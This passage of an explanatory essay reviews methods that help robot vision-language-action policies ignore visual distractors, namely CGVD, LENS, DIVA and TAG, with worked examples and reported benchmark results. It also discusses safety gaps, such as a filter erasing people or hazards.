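The researchers tested this on four precision tasks, such as pushing a 4.6 mm hose into a 5.0 mm opening. Successes rose from 154 to 183 out of 200, and the share of attention weight on regions people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. The method needs no human labels, but it adds two rounds of training.

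The evidence on distractors is much weaker. In tests with extra LEGO bricks scattered around the target, successes rose from 13 to 15 out of 20, which could easily be chance. Under a strong lamp, both versions succeeded 11 times.

The measure also finds whatever the policy already uses, even if the policy should ignore it. In the earlier calculation with bright tulips, the visitor supplied one tenth of the guide robot's steering and the tulips nine tenths. If blurring removes a signal completely, blurring the visitor makes the turn wrong by one tenth, and blurring the tulips makes it wrong by nine tenths. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81 times the square of the correct turn, so the tulips are rated 81 times as relevant as the visitor. Training on this result would make the robot attend even more to the tulips. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the first policy's biases can persist,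 and repeating the procedure for three more rounds brought little improvement.

### Erasing objects from the camera image

Some programs paint over distractors, such as tulips, before the image reaches the policy, so that the robot can't follow them. This doesn't require retraining the policy.

In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, Concept-Gated Visual Distillation (CGVD), on a simulated arm. Given the instruction "put spoon on towel", the program puts the spoon, the towel and the robot itself on a list of things to keep in the image. A second list contains likely distractors, such as forks and spatulas. A vision model searches the image for everything on both lists, and another model replaces the distractors with a plausible background.

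The vision model may take a spatula for the spoon, so the program compares its confidence in both names. Write *c* for its confidence that an object is the spoon and *g* for *c* minus its confidence that the same object is a distractor. The object's score is

(1 + *g*)·*c*.

In the paper's example, the model is 0.6 confident that a spatula is a spoon and 0.9 confident that it is a spatula, so *g* is −0.3 and the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. For comparison, a real spoon with made-up confidences of 0.8 and 0.2 would score 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The program protects only the object with the highest score.

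With 18 distractors that resembled the spoon in form or use, π0 put the spoon on the towel in 43.0% of 200 attempts without CGVD and 77.5% with it. Success with CGVD fell to 56.5% when the program filled the gaps left by erased objects with a plain average colour, and to 65.0% without the steps that separate real spoons from lookalikes. Preparing the first image took almost five seconds. The program then reused that image's painted background, which kept each later step to 421 milliseconds, compared with 317 without CGVD.

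Erasing clutter didn't always help, though. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, the policies without CGVD did slightly better with a moderate number of distractors than with none, and CGVD consistently lowered their success. Song and colleagues suggest that the policies had learned from scenes full of objects and used the surroundings as reference points. They also mention that flaws in the painted background could have disrupted the robot's view of the scene. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

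*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to choose which objects matter for the robot's goal, given an overhead image with a box around each object. The program then paints over the other objects and passes the edited image to π0.5. In simulated tasks that involved moving a bowl, adding extra bowls reduced the success rate from 85% to 50%, and LENS brought it back up to 69%. On a physical arm surrounded by toy fruit, LENS raised the number of successes from 2 to 18 out of 40. Queries took 1.76 seconds on average in the tests for which times were reported.

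The simulation gave the program exact outlines of every object, so poor outlines can't explain the remaining gap from 69% to 85%. Liao and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect selection and to the policy's difficulty with unfamiliar images. In one scene, GPT-4o kept a second possible destination because the instruction was ambiguous.

### Weakening signals instead of erasing objects

A gentler approach keeps the whole picture and turns down the parts that seem irrelevant. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVA*, add a small network that uses the instruction and the image to give every patch a relevance α between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the patch's token by α before it enters the main network. Inside the network, it also weakens the signal from any patch whose α is below 0.3, multiplying it at every layer by

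1 − 0.5·(1 − α).

For a butterfly with an α of 0.1, this factor is 0.55. Two layers would reduce the original signal to about 30%, not counting anything the layers add back. DIVA therefore never deletes a patch, but repeated weakening could still make a faint signal hard to use.

The relevance network learns from the same demonstrations as the policy, with no extra labels, so if tulips appear beside every visitor, it can't determine which of the two matters. It could also mark everything as relevant, so training adds a small penalty when the average α moves away from 0.4. In the reported experiments, the added modules trained for the last 10,000 of 160,000 steps, so adding DIVA to an existing robot requires further training.

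On the original LIBERO tasks, DIVA raised the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT from 96.6% to 98.0%. On the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus, the rate rose from 69.6% to 72.6%, and on those that rearranged the objects, from 74.2% to 76.3%. A physical arm also completed more trials with DIVA in every condition tested, including scenes with added distractors.

Two further tests help explain these results. When the relevance network used only the image and not the instruction, success on LIBERO fell to 95.4%, below the 96.5% of a comparable policy without DIVA. What stands out in an image is evidently a poor guide to what matters for the task. Removing too much context also did more harm in these tasks than leaving some distraction in. When Feng and colleagues lowered the target for average relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, with a matching change to the threshold, success dropped from 98.0% to 96.0%. Raising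 the target to 0.8 reduced it only to 97.0%.

### Comparing predictions with and without the object

A program can also run the policy on both the original and the edited image and compare the predictions. If erasing the visitor makes a left turn less likely, the visitor was a reason to turn left, and the program can give that reason more weight. Policy Contrastive Decoding and *Target-Agnostic Guidance* (TAG) both do this. Pathway-Separated Guidance, which corrected π0.5's reaches for moved groceries, made a related comparison by hiding words instead of objects.

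Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, use the rule

*v*′ = *v*₀ + *w*·(*v* − *v*₀),

where *v* is the policy's prediction from the original image and *v*₀ is its prediction from the edited one. With *w* = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction. A larger *w* amplifies whatever the erased part contributed.

For a policy that chooses among separate actions, the same rule can work on the logarithms of their probabilities. Let *p* be an action's probability with the original image and *p*₀ its probability with the edited one. With *w* = 2, the action's score is *p*²/*p*₀, and dividing each score by the total gives the new probabilities. Here is an invented step for the guide robot, with the visitor on its left and a butterfly on its right:

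| Action | Original image | Visitor erased | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, to the visitor | 35% | 10% | 0.35²/0.10 = 1.225 | 72% |
| Turn right, to the butterfly | 45% | 60% | 0.45²/0.60 = 0.338 | 20% |
| Wait | 20% | 30% | 0.20²/0.30 = 0.133 | 8% |

The robot was going to follow the butterfly, but now it turns to the visitor. The butterfly appears in both images, so much of its influence cancels out.

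The result depends on erasing the right thing. If a program mistook the butterfly for the target and erased it, the policy might choose left with 55% probability, right with 10% and waiting with 35%. The same calculation would then raise the butterfly's probability from 45% to 86%.

Erasing too much can also cause trouble. Suppose the edited image contains neither visitor nor butterfly, and the policy gives each turn 20% and waiting 60%. After amplification, the probability of turning right is 60%, while the probability of turning left rises only from 35% to 36%. The difference between the two images now includes the butterfly's influence, so the program amplifies that too.

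This matters because one of the two main versions of TAG compares the original image with one of the bare background, without the target, the robot's arm or any other movable object. The other version uses a completely black image. Zhou and colleagues treat the difference as an estimate of the target's contribution. They prefer the bare background because it is stable and should give a cleaner estimate of the background's influence. But a distractor's influence can't cancel out if the distractor is missing from the comparison image. They also consider erasing only the target, which fits their stated aim better but requires a program to find the target correctly.

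On the original LIBERO tasks, TAG raised π0.5's success rate from 95.2% to 97.9% with the bare background and 97.7% with the black image. Most of the improvement came in the longest tasks, where success rose from 89.6% to 97.0% with the bare background. The black image did nearly as well, so precise erasure seems to have mattered little there. A policy can do well on the original LIBERO tasks by going to remembered places, so these results are weak evidence that the arm chooses the right object in a new arrangement. But Zhou and colleagues also report gains on LIBERO-Plus and another benchmark, VLABench.

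TAG needs two predictions at each step and a change in training. In 10% of training examples, the program replaces the image with one with the target erased, so that the policy later gives sensible predictions for such images. The LIBERO comparison doesn't separate the effect of this training from the effect of contrasting the two predictions.

### Who decides what is relevant

A program that selects what a robot sees needs a measurable signal of relevance, which becomes a new proxy. With LENS, the proxy is GPT-4o's list of objects. If GPT-4o leaves out an important object, π0.5 can't compensate, because that object is no longer in its image.

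In another LENS experiment, a physical arm had to push a block through clutter, using a controller that calculates contacts between objects. GPT-4o chose which objects the controller should consider, and chose again after a failure. The arm eventually succeeded in 80% of trials, but some of the successes came only in the second or third round of selection. Liao and colleagues suggest that the early lists may have left out objects that the arm or the block would touch.

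This kind of correction works only for mistakes that stop the robot from finishing, because the program requests a new list only after a time-out or an error code. If the guide robot bumped into a child but still reached the glasshouse on time, it might trigger neither. The version of LENS that edits images for π0.5 doesn't request a new list after the first, because the tasks are short.

The requested object may also be missing. CGVD protects the highest-scoring candidate, and its published procedure sets no minimum score. With no spoon on the table, it could therefore protect the spatula, which scored 0.42, as if it were the spoon. The robot should instead stop and report that there is no spoon. Neither Song and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues test this case; their scenes always contain the requested object. TAG's training could even encourage the wrong response, since it removes the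 target from some images but apparently keeps the demonstrated movement. A policy might learn from this to reach for things that aren't there.

The most serious error is erasing a person or obstacle. The instruction "Take me to the glasshouse" mentions neither the child on the path nor the hose across it, so a model that keeps only what the instruction seems to require might remove both. CGVD has a further weakness because it reuses its first painted background in later frames. It restores the robot's own arm on top of the painted areas, but the paper describes no such protection for anything else that moves into them. A hand that reached into one of these areas after the start could be invisible to the policy.

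Neither the CGVD paper nor the LENS paper reports a test in which the program erases a person or a hazard. Their experiments measure whether the robot completes tabletop tasks, so the higher success rates are no evidence that a robot using the edited images is safe around people. Feng and colleagues chose to weaken signals partly because things outside the instruction may still matter for avoiding obstacles, but their success rates don't measure collisions.

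LENS also has a version for conventional motion planners, which handles this problem better. The planner doesn't consider picking up or moving objects that GPT-4o labels irrelevant, but it still includes them in collision checks, so it has to avoid them. A guide robot could use the same division. Its policy could work from an image with the tulips and butterflies edited out, while a separate system used the unedited image to stop the wheels for anything in the way. The staff could test this by placing a child-sized dummy on the path before some tours and pushing it in front of the robot during others.
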